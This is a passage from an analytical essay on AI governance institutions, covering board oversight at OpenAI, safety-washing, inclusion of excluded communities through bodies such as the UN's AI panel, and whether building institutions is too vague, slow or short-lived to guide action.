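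OpenAI's board faced such a test in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days later, while most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that the board acted because trust had broken down, not because of safety concerns. But the episode shows that people with no legal right to overrule a body may still be able to do it.

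OpenAI has since given its Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to halt a release, even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. On paper, that is a better answer to the first question than Anthropic's. The authority is also harder to withdraw quietly, because OpenAI agreed to it in a memorandum with California's attorney general. However, the committee is part of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and Stokel-Walker notes that many of the nonprofit's directors are also on the commercial company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, is not on that board.

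### Safety-washing

Critics accuse a developer of *safety-washing*, the AI safety counterpart of ethics-washing, when it presents ordinary product work or a minor precaution as progress against serious dangers. Zhu found that developers' announcements left out weakened commitments more often than improved ones, which fits this description but doesn't prove intent.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured another form of ethics-washing in *Safetywashing*. They combined many language models' scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, then checked how closely scores on each of a range of safety tests followed it. If a safety score rises with capability, a company can train a larger model, do no extra safety work, and announce that the model is safer.

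Scores on many of the safety tests correlated strongly with capability, including scores on a popular test of truthfulness and one of moral knowledge. Scores on others did not, such as some tests of social bias and of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Ren and colleagues recommend that researchers report this correlation for every new safety test.

If a safety test's scores correlate highly with capability, they are poor evidence of safety effort, but the test can still be useful. If a more capable model repeats fewer medical myths, patients who use it benefit, whatever the cause. The models in the study are long out of date, and newer safety tests may not show the same correlation.

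### Against dismissing everything

Bietti warns that the campaign against ethics-washing has produced an opposite mistake, which she calls "ethics bashing". Critics reduce ethics to a company's boards and codes, then dismiss the whole subject along with them. In her account, they see moral philosophy as public relations, a rival to political organising, or academic talk detached from the real world. She sees it as a way of asking whether a practice is justified, including whether a company should set up its own ethics board at all.

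Biopolitical Philosophy's *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026) comes close to what she has in mind. The post calls it naive, even ridiculous, to think that "techno-capitalists" have a legitimate interest in ethics, and says they typically hire ethicists to rubber-stamp their projects. That may be true of some companies, but Axon's ethics board did change what the company sold for several years. A critic who assumes it of every company can't be persuaded by such evidence, because even a company that listens to its ethicists will look cunning.

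Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, gives a different reason not to stop at accusations of ethics-washing, arguing that criticising AI can become a way of hiding our own responsibility for the values and behaviour that AI systems embody.

Some weak bodies may also be worth tolerating, because a body created for show can become powerful later. Its staff may take the job seriously, and critics can press its founders to keep their public promises. After a scandal, legislators may find it quicker to strengthen an existing body than to create one.

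Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to oversee American railways. When the president of one railway wanted to get rid of it in 1892, his lawyer, Richard Olney, advised him not to try. Olney explained that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Five years later the Supreme Court ruled that the commission had no power to set rates. Congress learned from such defeats which powers the commission lacked, and in 1906 it let the commission set maximum rates.

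It took 19 years, though, and one success can't show how many decorative bodies never gained real influence. Olney had also predicted that the commission would increasingly adopt the railways' view as it grew older. Many economists later thought he was right, and Congress abolished the commission in 1995.

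## Giving excluded communities a say

A body that oversees AI hears constantly from AI companies, which employ people to answer its letters and attend its meetings, but it may never hear from a mother who lost her benefits because software marked her as a likely fraudster, or from a country with no AI company and no delegate at the talks. Leaving them out is arguably unfair and can also make the body worse at its job.

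### Who is left out

Within countries, the people with the least say are often those whom officials and employers score, watch or manage with AI. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits and ordered many to repay large sums. One of its models had treated a lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk. The parents knew the accusations were false, but for years officials and courts mostly believed the tax authority. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

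Participation is just as unequal between countries. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body of 40 experts, reports that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. The figure of 118 comes from an earlier UN count of membership in seven non-UN initiatives, so it leaves out the UN's own forum, which opened in 2026.

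Giving a country a seat at a summit doesn't ensure that its excluded communities have a say. A Kenyan minister at the summit may know little about the Kenyans who label violent images for foreign AI companies, and may put keeping the companies' business ahead of those workers' interests.

### Two reasons to include them

The first argument is that excluded people know things the body needs to know. Tigrinya has 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The Panel's report cites machine translations into Tigrinya that turned smallpox into syphilis, and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. A nurse who speaks the language would notice these errors at once, while excellent evaluators in London could test the same model for months and miss them. Models also produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text, so a model that passes a safety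 test in English can still be unsafe in those languages.

The other argument is that people have a right to a say in decisions that seriously affect them, even if they have nothing new to tell the experts. For example, a patient who knows nothing about surgery still has the right to refuse an operation.

These arguments can lead to different designs. A body that only wants knowledge could hire Tigrinya-speaking testers, and once it had their results it would owe their neighbours nothing more. But if the neighbours have a right to a say, the body must also give them some influence over the decision, even if they use it in a way the experts think is mistaken.

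The argument from rights is harder to limit. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, and no institution could give all of them a vote on every rule. Its defenders usually reply that people should have more say the more they stand to lose. Elections already give many people some say over their own government's rules, but a Kenyan cannot vote out an American official who lets a dangerous model go on sale.

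### From being informed to sharing power

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on public participation, published *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*. She had seen officials invite poor residents to meetings about rebuilding their neighbourhoods and then carry on as planned. The table applies the ladder's eight rungs to a benefits office that wants to buy fraud-detection software.

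| Rung | What people get | At the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, therapy | No say; officials try to win them over or correct their attitudes | Claimants attend a talk on why they should trust the software |
| Informing | Facts, usually in one direction | Claimants receive a letter saying that software will score them |
| Consultation | A chance to comment | Claimants fill in a survey, which managers may ignore |
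| Placation | A few seats, with no power to win a vote | Two claimants join a committee of fifteen |
| Partnership | A share of the decision | The office needs the claimants' agreement to switch the software on |
| Delegated power, citizen control | Most or all of the decision | Claimants hold most of the seats on the board that decides |

Arnstein called informing, consultation and placation "tokenism" because people may speak but have no assurance that anyone will act on what they say. This is a little harsh on consultation, since a survey may be enough if the office only needs to know that three families often share an address and someone reads the responses. But a survey doesn't satisfy a right to a say, which requires at least some power to contest the result.

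A higher rung on Arnstein's ladder isn't always better. Few people would want a neighbourhood meeting to control tests for biological weapons. Arnstein admitted that the ladder treats the powerless as a single group, when they often disagree among themselves.

*Participation-washing*, the counterpart of ethics-washing, is consulting people for appearance without letting them affect the decision. *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), by Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss and colleagues, discusses this danger and distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice. In participation as work, people contribute labour. For example, people who solve picture puzzles to prove they are human have helped to label training data, usually unpaid and often without knowing it. In consultation, designers ask for opinions at certain points in a project. Participation as justice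 requires a long relationship in which people share power. A company misleads the public if it collects free labour or a few opinions and calls this democracy.

Sloane and colleagues want organisations to recognise and pay for such work, and to keep a shared record of participation that failed. The record would be especially useful because organisers have more reason to publicise a lively workshop than to report that managers ignored it.

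### Six things a body can offer

Founders can start by giving these communities seats on the board. A single representative on a board of twenty can ask awkward questions but is easily outvoted, and can hardly speak for millions of people. The Global Fund, which pays for programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, handles this better. Its board has twenty voting members, half from the donors' side and half from the side of the countries and communities that use the money. The second half includes a seat for people affected by the diseases. A decision needs a two-thirds majority in each half, so the donors can't outvote the people they fund.

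Control of the agenda can matter more than a vote. If a city asks residents only where to put its facial-recognition cameras, they have no chance to say that they don't want any. A body can let outside members add items to the agenda and see a contract before anyone signs it. This takes little effort, but it has to happen early, because officials who have spent a year choosing a system will not want to hear that they shouldn't have one.

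*Paid time and translation* determine who can use these rights. A night cleaner may lose a day's wages by attending a hearing that a lobbyist is paid to attend. Translation also has to cover the documents people need before the meeting. According to the *Preliminary Report* page of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the UN offers the summary of this expert panel's report in six languages but the full text only in English and French.

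A *right to complain* helps people who couldn't have known in advance that a system would harm them. Since 1993, people harmed by a project the World Bank finances have been able to complain to its Inspection Panel without going through their own government. The panel investigates whether the bank broke its own rules, but it can't order compensation. A similar channel for AI would let people in a country with no seat start an inquiry. However, it would come too late to prevent the first harm, and many people never learn that AI played a part in a decision about them.

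Citizens' assemblies bring together people chosen largely at random, give them several days with experts, and ask for a recommendation. In 2019, two British juries of 18 people each spent five days considering whether accuracy or explanations mattered more in an AI system. They preferred accuracy in the medical examples, but gave explanations at least as much weight in decisions about jobs and criminal justice. The organisers concluded that the public may value explanations in medicine less than professionals often assume. People without technical training can judge a trade-off like this, even though they couldn't have measured the systems' accuracy.

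Random selection can also miss the people most affected. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a random assembly of 100 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from it (0.99^100). For 36 people, the number on the two juries, the chance is 70%. The organisers of an assembly on welfare software should therefore select a higher proportion of claimants than there is in the population.

The strongest option is a *veto*. It works best when a group is easy to identify and owns something that others want. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected recordings to build speech recognition for the Māori language and refused to hand them to a foreign company. A veto works badly when many groups each hold one. If ten groups would each independently approve a sensible proposal 90% of the time, all ten would approve it only 35% of the time. For a model used worldwide, it seems more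 practical to give groups a right to delay a decision and demand a published answer.

### A public constitution for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. Anthropic was already training its models with a "constitution", a list of principles chosen by its employees that a model uses to judge its own answers. The organisers recruited a sample meant to reflect the US population in age, gender, income and geography.

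The participants used Polis, an online platform where people write statements and vote on one another's. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The software sorted the participants into groups with similar opinions, and the organisers favoured statements that had support in every group. The organisers then combined similar statements and reworded them as instructions for a model. The public's list shared about half of its ideas with Anthropic's, but the public's list gave more weight to impartiality and to making the chatbot accessible, for example to people with disabilities.

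Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues reported the results in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). They trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less bias on nine social dimensions, such as age and disability, and did about as well at language and mathematics. The results therefore didn't support the common fear that public input would make a model noticeably worse.

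When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights. The change was small, but many consultations lead to no traceable change. Anthropic still decided which principle to adopt, so the exercise counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder, however democratic the voting was. The organisers also had to decide which statements to remove and how to reword the rest. Everyone who took part lived in the United States, although people in many other countries would use the models.

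### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN has made the largest attempt to include countries that other forums leave out. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed by consensus to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss it. Neither can make or enforce rules.

Anyone could apply to join the Panel. The United Nations' *FAQ* reports more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General chose 40 people for their expertise, while also considering discipline, gender, region and governments' nominations. No more than two members could share a nationality or employer. The 19 women and 21 men chosen come from 37 countries, and eight of them are African.

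Those numbers change if one counts members by where they work. Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Diversity of Thought and Experience*, found that more than half of the 40 were based in Europe or North America, including nine in the United States, and only three in Africa. He doesn't think this cancels the benefit, since a Senegalese scientist at Princeton still knows Senegal. That seems right for the knowledge argument, although someone who left fifteen years ago may know less about how people there use AI now. Both counts give less support to the rights argument, because no member represents a country or was elected by the people affected.

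The General Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records that the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members recorded no vote. The delegate of the United States, the country with the most frontier developers, called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian member, a manager at the state-owned bank Sberbank.

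The Panel first met on 3 March and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The report covered seven areas, from AI science to human rights, and warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with what AI can do. It gave every government the same figures on how concentrated AI is, with the United States holding 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China 15%. It also listed open questions, including whether most existing governance measures work. As its mandate required, the Panel recommended no policies, and it left out military AI on the General Assembly's instructions. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai praised the experts for agreeing on so much in so little time.

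#### Speed, depth and agreement

The Panel was fast partly because governments didn't have to approve its text. The UN's climate panel takes six or seven years over each cycle of reports, far too long for AI, and governments approve its summaries line by line. But a government that has approved a summary can't easily dismiss it afterwards, and the AI panel gave up that advantage.

Developing countries had wanted governments to have a larger role in the Panel. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 of them, writes that the bloc asked for governments to have some guidance over how the Panel was run and a bigger part in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for political influence. Scientists who answer to ministers may soften their findings, but for a country with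 few well-known AI researchers, a government's nomination may be the surest way to get an expert onto the Panel.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a council of 40 member states beside a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts, with four more working groups of similar size. This would have separated the people who represent countries from those who judge evidence, but it would also have required coordinating more people and probably delayed the first report. The General Assembly instead asked a single group of 40 to be both expert and broadly representative.

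Wide participation made agreement harder at the Dialogue, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. It drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). The EU and Australia wanted AI governance to rest on international human-rights law. The joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, didn't mention human rights. Uruguay, which had spoken for the bloc in February, did mention them in its own statement. A bloc gives small states more influence but can hide what some of them think. Access to AI technology came up most often and seemed the most likely theme to produce commitments.

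Two months later, the chairs' summary still recorded different views on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The second Dialogue will meet in New York in May, and the next chairs have to seek "common understandings" on priorities before a UN review in September 2027. As far as is known, the process has not yet changed any rule or company decision, though the Dialogue has met only once.

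#### Is the Panel independent?

Critics worry more about money and industry than about governments. Oweke points out that four members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists members from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. These four can't outvote the other 36, but they may be reluctant to support findings that would hurt their employers.

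The Panel's donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder. Tech Policy Press's *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* criticizes the Panel for naming its donors but not the amounts they gave. The Panel also didn't explain how it manages members' interests or settles disagreements. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close ties between the Panel and people who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

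Such ties don't show that anyone changed a finding, and the report was unflattering to the industry. It warned that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions. Members must disclose their interests to the UN, and the UN doesn't review their findings. But outsiders can't assess those interests because the declarations aren't public. Publishing them, along with the sums and the rules for handling disagreement, would answer much of the criticism. Britain asked for those rules on the day of the appointments.

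### A treaty that Africa didn't help to write

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. It had invited countries from outside Europe to negotiate, and eleven did. According to Schwab and colleagues, five were Latin American and the rest were mostly rich countries, such as Japan and the United States. None came from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Cameroon and Ghana joined the committee as observers in 2025, after the text was final.

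Although a European organisation has no duty to include Africa in everything it does, it meant this treaty for countries beyond Europe too, and others can join only on terms that somebody else wrote. By July 2025 the treaty had 16 signatories, none of them from the *Global Majority*. Okolo and Raji (2026) use this term in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* for economically marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. Even the five Latin American countries that helped negotiate the treaty had not signed by then, so taking part in the talks doesn't guarantee that a country will want the result.

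Almost every country could speak at the UN in Geneva, where nobody was writing binding rules, while a much smaller group wrote the treaty. If this pattern continues, excluded countries will gain seats mainly in the forums whose decisions matter least.

### Seats in global bodies, or stronger regional ones

Some scholars doubt that more seats would be enough, even on a powerful body. In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac argue that the AI industry repeats colonial patterns. Companies take data and cheap labour from poorer countries, try out risky products there, and leave the rules to people in richer ones. One of their examples is Cambridge Analytica, which worked on elections in Kenya and Nigeria before it became notorious for its work in the United States and Britain. They want people at the centre of the industry to learn from those at its margins,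 not only help them.

Okolo and Raji apply a similar argument to governance. Countries that depend on foreign models also tend to import foreign rules, particularly the EU's, which may assume regulators and courts that those countries don't have. Okolo and Raji say inclusion should mean helping to start an agreement, not being invited to sign a finished one.

This critique explains well why adding a representative from an excluded community may change little, but it is less helpful in deciding what a particular rule should require. "Global Majority" also covers countries with very different interests, from China, which has frontier AI developers, to Tuvalu. The government of a formerly colonised country can still use AI against its own minorities, so giving governments power won't necessarily empower the people they rule.

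One reply is that excluded states should put their effort into regional bodies, where they can set the agenda. The African Union's AI strategy of July 2024 covers risks that particularly matter to its members, such as data centres competing for scarce water and the loss of indigenous knowledge. At a summit in Rwanda in April 2025, 49 of the union's 55 member states endorsed a declaration on AI, and a $60 billion investment fund was proposed. ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, published a guide in 2024 with case studies and templates that companies can use to assess their own systems. Okolo, interviewed in AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), recommends more exchanges of this kind between Majority World countries and warns against partnerships with large technology companies.

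*Pragmatic pluralism* (2025) studies 327 policy documents from the African Union, ASEAN, the G20 and the Asia-Pacific forum APEC. It presents such forums as a "third path" between the great powers, representing 62% of the world's economy. That figure overstates the excluded countries' share, because the United States and China both belong to the G20 and APEC.

The African strategy and the ASEAN guide are both non-binding, and neither comes with a body that can test a model or punish a developer. A regional organisation also can't make a company in California comply unless its members together control a market the company doesn't want to lose. The Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa* therefore treats global governance as necessary but not sufficient, and recommends that the African Union take part in it while African countries cooperate more with one another. Nalwoga, writing for the African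 policy organisation CIPESA, suggests using the Union's strategy to prepare common negotiating positions.

The UN's experts mention a more practical step: building regional AI safety institutes. Few African governments could afford a good testing team alone, but several could share one. Its staff could test models in Amharic, Hausa and Swahili, or on scams that use mobile money, and publish what they found. African delegates could then bring their own evidence to Geneva or New York instead of relying on tests that companies and richer governments had designed for other people.

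## Is institution-building too vague to guide action?

People deciding how to spend a career or a grant may find "build better institutions" too vague to act on, unlike a fairly definite proposal such as a shared African institute that tests models in Amharic and Hausa. By "too vague" they might mean that institution-building leads to no definite product, that nobody could measure its success, that it takes too long, or that advanced AI will soon make today's institutions obsolete.

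### No definite product

In *AI Governance*, the political scientist Dafoe (2020) describes a "product model" of research, in which funders pay for written answers to specific questions. Like a team developing a vaccine, the researchers know what they are trying to produce and can tell when they have produced it. Dafoe thinks this model badly undervalues research on AI governance. He prefers a "field-building model", in which most of the value comes from the process of writing the paper. Researchers learn the subject, get to know engineers and officials, train younger colleagues and gain enough standing for a minister to listen to them. He estimates that perhaps 80% of the value lies outside the written product.

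That figure is a guess, and Dafoe was running a research group of this kind at the time. It has some anecdotal support, since Jade Leung, the former chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, was an early member of his group. Dafoe adds that writing good papers may still be the best way to build the field. Governments similarly fund basic research projects on their merits, although much of the public benefit comes from the people those projects train. A young researcher can therefore start with a definite question, such as how to verify the size of a training run.

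Dafoe's main example is the attempt to control nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee the need for global control. But when governments tried to agree on it in 1945 and 1946, the result depended on things nobody could have planned for decades earlier, including espionage, disputes over Eastern Europe and the personalities of a few officials. The most serious American plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, drew on the technical knowledge of scientists such as Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, nearly stopped the plan. Bernard Baruch, who presented it to the United Nations, changed it and argued for it poorly. Dafoe concludes that a blueprint for controlling AI written many years ahead would almost certainly fail, and that it is better to have experts ready whom decision-makers trust.

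The example only partly supports him. Excellent experts were available in 1946, but the negotiations still failed. Expertise may have been necessary for a good plan, but it wasn't enough to get the Soviet Union to accept one.

Building an organisation is also a more definite task than building a field. A bill can name a body, list its tasks and authorise a budget, as the one for the American testing centre did. Smaller tasks can be more definite still. Schwab and colleagues break a duty to report serious AI incidents into four parts: who receives the report, what triggers it, how soon it is due, and what happens to a company that doesn't send it. In twenty jurisdictions they found 27 provisions that require or recommend some kind of reporting. Only three of these state both a deadline and a consequence, and one of the three applies only to Brazil's courts. A legislator in most of these places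 could start by adding the missing parts.

Deciding which of these tasks matter most is harder. People who fund AI governance have struggled to identify *intermediate goals*, which are achievements in the next few years that would make a good long-term outcome more likely. One grantmaker warned that several people had tried and found the work very hard. A policy adviser replied that hardly anyone seemed to have tried, since the adviser had seen few lists of possible goals and few exercises that worked through different futures. Research groups had told the adviser that some other organisation should do this work. The adviser's own goal was to equip influential people to make good decisions about AI in a crisis, which led to specific proposals such as clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI software.

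The grantmaker answered that people had done a fair amount of this work in private, but it had usually failed to convince anyone who didn't already agree. There was no consensus even on making governments better informed about AI, partly because some people doubted that it would be decisive. Publishing more of the work would help, since it can't persuade people who never see it. But some of the disagreement comes from different expectations about AI. As Dafoe explains, people who expect one developer to build a superintelligent system soon have good reason to concentrate on the few companies that might do it. People who expect the danger to come from many sources, such as cyberweapons and mass unemployment, have more reason to strengthen institutions generally.

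### A plan with a budget

*Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) shows how specific a proposal can be. Wallsten, an economist who heads the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote the plan in his own name. He argues that AI governance lacks basic concepts. "AI safety", for example, means at least four different things to different groups, so people at summits talk past each other.

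Wallsten's model is the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that became independent in 1948. Over about fifteen years, RAND and researchers connected with it developed much of the vocabulary of nuclear strategy. One of their ideas was second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a surprise attack. If both sides have it, neither gains by attacking first. He wants a small institute to develop comparable ideas for AI.

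| Question | Answer in the plan |
|---|---|
| How many people? | Ten senior scholars, four postdoctoral researchers, 12 other staff and 20 to 30 visitors a year |
| What would it cost? | $3–5 million in the first year, rising to $11.62 million a year by the fifth |
| Where would it be? | Away from Washington, Brussels and other political capitals |
| Would it need access to companies' models? | No, because it would study incentives and institutions |
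| What would it produce? | Yearly reviews of whether safety frameworks constrain developers, models of competition, scenarios for regulators and analyses of incidents |
| What would count as failure? | Not having informed a single policy, regulatory or corporate decision after five years |
| What one problem would unite the work? | Open |
| Would it start from one country's point of view? | Open |

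The first of the two open questions is the more serious. RAND's nuclear strategists shared the goal of minimising the chance of a catastrophic war. Wallsten admits that AI governance has no such shared goal, and that without one, clever people will produce clever work on questions that may not matter. He makes finding the right questions the institute's first task. That is reasonable, but a donor would know the institute's cost and not what it would study in its third year.

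The funding is less settled than the budget. Wallsten would like AI developers to give an irrevocable $250 million, without getting board seats or a veto. At 5% a year this would yield $12.5 million, enough to cover the costs. But his itemised budget assumes no endowment income, and he suggests combining money from foundations, government grants and paying corporate members. The Santa Fe Institute, his structural model, was supposed to have a $300 million endowment. Forty years later it spends about $9–11 million a year and has recurring deficits. The proposed institute might therefore depend for years on the kinds of funders it was meant to be independent of.

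The five-year test is also too easy. The institute could pass by informing one minor decision, after spending between $35 million and $47 million. Wallsten wants outside reviewers with no stake in the institute's survival, and they could set a higher standard at the start. They might ask, for example, whether a regulator had dropped or rewritten a rule because of the research.

Wallsten argues that an unnecessary institute would waste about $12 million a year, while lacking the right concepts in a decade could cost far more. The same argument could justify almost any cheap project. At full size the institute would cost about $116 million over ten years, so it would need roughly a 12% chance of preventing a $1 billion policy mistake to be worth the money, and nobody knows whether it has that chance.

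Wallsten also considers a deeper version of the vagueness objection, that if experts can't define the problem, there may not be a single problem for an institution to solve. Few states had nuclear weapons, whereas millions of people use AI for different purposes. AI governance might grow as the internet's did, from technical standards, competition and a patchwork of laws. He replies that the internet's development also left failures that democracies have spent two decades trying to correct. The reply is fair, but it supports having capable regulators at least as much as having a research institute.

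### How would anyone know it was working?

An institute can hire its scholars and publish its reviews without making anyone safer, and the same is true of a regulator. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy. An evaluator gathers a country's official AI documents up to a fixed date, scores them from 1 to 5 on a long list of narrow questions, and must cite the provision behind each score. Four of the questions concern the bodies that oversee AI.

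| Subject | Score of 1 | Score of 3 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated body | Nobody is responsible | A body has an unclear or limited mandate | A body has a clear mandate for all major areas |
| Independence and authority | Neither is specified | There are some safeguards, but legal powers are limited or unclear | Strong guarantees of independence come with broad powers to investigate and enforce |
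| Resources and expertise | Not mentioned | There are some resources, but too few for the mandate | Long-term funding is protected, with plans to recruit and keep experts |
| Coordination with other agencies | Not mentioned | Officials meet occasionally | A permanent arrangement has its own resources and rules for sharing information |

These questions make "a strong institution" much less vague. A minister whose agency scores 3 for resources can read what a 5 requires and ask the treasury for it. The framework gives a 1 when a provision doesn't exist, but no score when the evaluator couldn't establish whether one exists.

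The overall score is much less useful for this purpose. Its five categories have equal weight, and institutional capacity is one of six criteria in its category, so institutional capacity counts for one-thirtieth of the total. A country that improved from 1 to 5 on all four questions would raise its overall score by only 0.13 points (4 ÷ 30). Prabhakar and colleagues sensibly advise readers to start with the separate results.

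Combining independence and authority in one score also makes some institutions hard to rate. The EU's AI Office has strong powers but is part of the Commission, so it arguably has too little independence for a 4. A 3 doesn't fit either, because it describes institutions with limited or unclear powers. Scoring independence and authority separately would solve this.

A larger problem is that the framework measures documents rather than results. The American testing centre never had a legal guarantee of independence, so its score on that question would hardly have changed as it lost most of its influence. Britain's institute would score poorly on the same question despite all its testing. Prabhakar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can underrate bodies that work well without detailed published rules, and overrate laws that nobody enforces properly. They have not yet applied the method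 to any country's complete set of documents, so it is unclear how often two evaluators would agree.

Measuring results is especially hard when the aim is to prevent rare disasters. Suppose a regulator halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The chance of avoiding one for ten years rises from 82% to 90%. A decade without a catastrophe would be likely even if the regulator did nothing useful, so it would be weak evidence of success.

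Smaller incidents are more common and we could learn more from them, but many governments don't collect reports of them. Eight of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have no provision for reporting serious incidents from general-purpose AI. No document in their sample creates a body to combine reports from different developers, so a failure that appeared once in each of five companies' models might look like five unrelated accidents.

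Early on, a new body could therefore start collecting the evidence by which others will judge it. A testing institute could publish how many flaws it reported to each developer and how many the developer had fixed after 90 days. The counts could include flaws too dangerous to describe. These figures would show whether developers acted on the institute's findings, though not how many disasters it had prevented.

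### Is it too slow?

Governments can set up institutions quickly, despite the reputation institutions have for slowness. Britain opened its AI institute eleven months after the release of ChatGPT. The nuclear record seems to fit that reputation better, since eleven years passed between the Acheson–Lilienthal Report and the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

| Organisation | Starting point | Result | Time taken |
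|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Acheson–Lilienthal Report, March 1946 | Agency founded, July 1957 | 11 years |
| US Atomic Energy Commission | First use of the bomb, August 1945 | Commission took control, January 1947 | 17 months |
| UK AI Safety Institute | Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | Institute opened, November 2023 | 11 months |
| EU AI Office | Proposal for the AI Act, April 2021 | Power to fine developers of general-purpose models, August 2026 | 5 years and 4 months |

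Comparing eleven years with eleven months is a little unfair to the nuclear diplomats, because the IAEA needed a treaty among rival states, while the British institute needed only a decision by British ministers. A closer match for the institute is the US Atomic Energy Commission, a national body that took control of the American nuclear programme within 17 months of Hiroshima, though it had far more power than the institute has. The IAEA took less than four years from President Eisenhower's proposal in December 1953. Most of the earlier delay came from the Cold War, and drafting the agency's rules faster would not have removed it.

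National bodies can start quickly when a government wants them. Giving them authority over companies takes longer because legislators have to define duties and penalties, and agreements between rivals take longest. A government worried about speed could begin with a national testing team and add powers later, though a hasty design can be hard to change.

Speed also matters because of politics. Wallsten describes a model by the economist Steven Callander in which policymakers need time to learn about a new industry, but meanwhile the industry becomes rich and powerful enough to influence the rules. A government that waits for a perfect design may no longer be able to impose it. Wallsten also worries about acting too soon, because a bad rule can channel investment in the wrong direction, and in a fast-moving field the mistake soon becomes expensive to undo.

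His own institute would be slow by this standard. If about three generations of frontier models come out each year, some fifteen would appear between the institute's opening and its reaching full size. It might still produce lasting ideas, but it couldn't help much with a decision due next spring.

Schwab and colleagues cite a Chatham House argument that meaningful global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where governments can build on existing institutions. If that is right, even a small and somewhat ineffective body may be worth having beforehand. Governments could expand it within weeks of a serious accident, while a new organisation would still be hiring.

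### Will advanced AI make institutions obsolete?

Some researchers describe AI safety as a never-ending institutional task. They compare AI to nuclear technology. Engineers can largely make nuclear weapons do what their owners intend, but the weapons remain dangerous because people may choose to use them. Similarly, an AI system that reliably obeys its owner is safe only if the owner is careful and well-meaning, and if many such systems together don't cause harm that nobody intended. These researchers would put more effort into helping governments understand AI, holding developers accountable and preparing for disasters.

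Critics of this view expect the task, and today's difficulties with agencies and treaties, to last a few decades at most. Once AI systems are vastly more competent than people, they argue, coordination problems will look completely different, because greater intelligence can solve most of them. People will also have handed much of the control to AI, or to people whose abilities AI has enhanced. The critics think the most important question in the meantime is whether these successors will share our preferences, which they consider largely a technical question.

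This reply is right that a body designed in 2026 may be useless in 2060. It is less convincing about coordination. Suppose each of two developers gains by releasing its model first, whatever the other does. Making both more intelligent doesn't remove that gain. They need a way to check on each other and a reason not to cheat. Advanced AI might make checking much easier, for instance by examining records that no human team could read, but each side would still have to trust the system that did it. Greater intelligence can also make cheating harder to detect.

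The two sides also disagree less about the near future than about the distant one. If people will hand over much of their control to AI systems within twenty years, somebody has to judge during those years whether the systems are fit to receive it. A testing body that took two years to build could help for eighteen years, but a programme that took fifteen years to develop its basic concepts, as nuclear strategy did, could use them for only five. If the handover came in three years, existing bodies would matter far more than any new one.

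New institutions may become obsolete, which is a reason to build them quickly and make their mandates easy to revise. It is a weak reason to build none, because if the critics' forecast is right, the next few decades will be unusually important.

### Compared with liability, technical work and a halt

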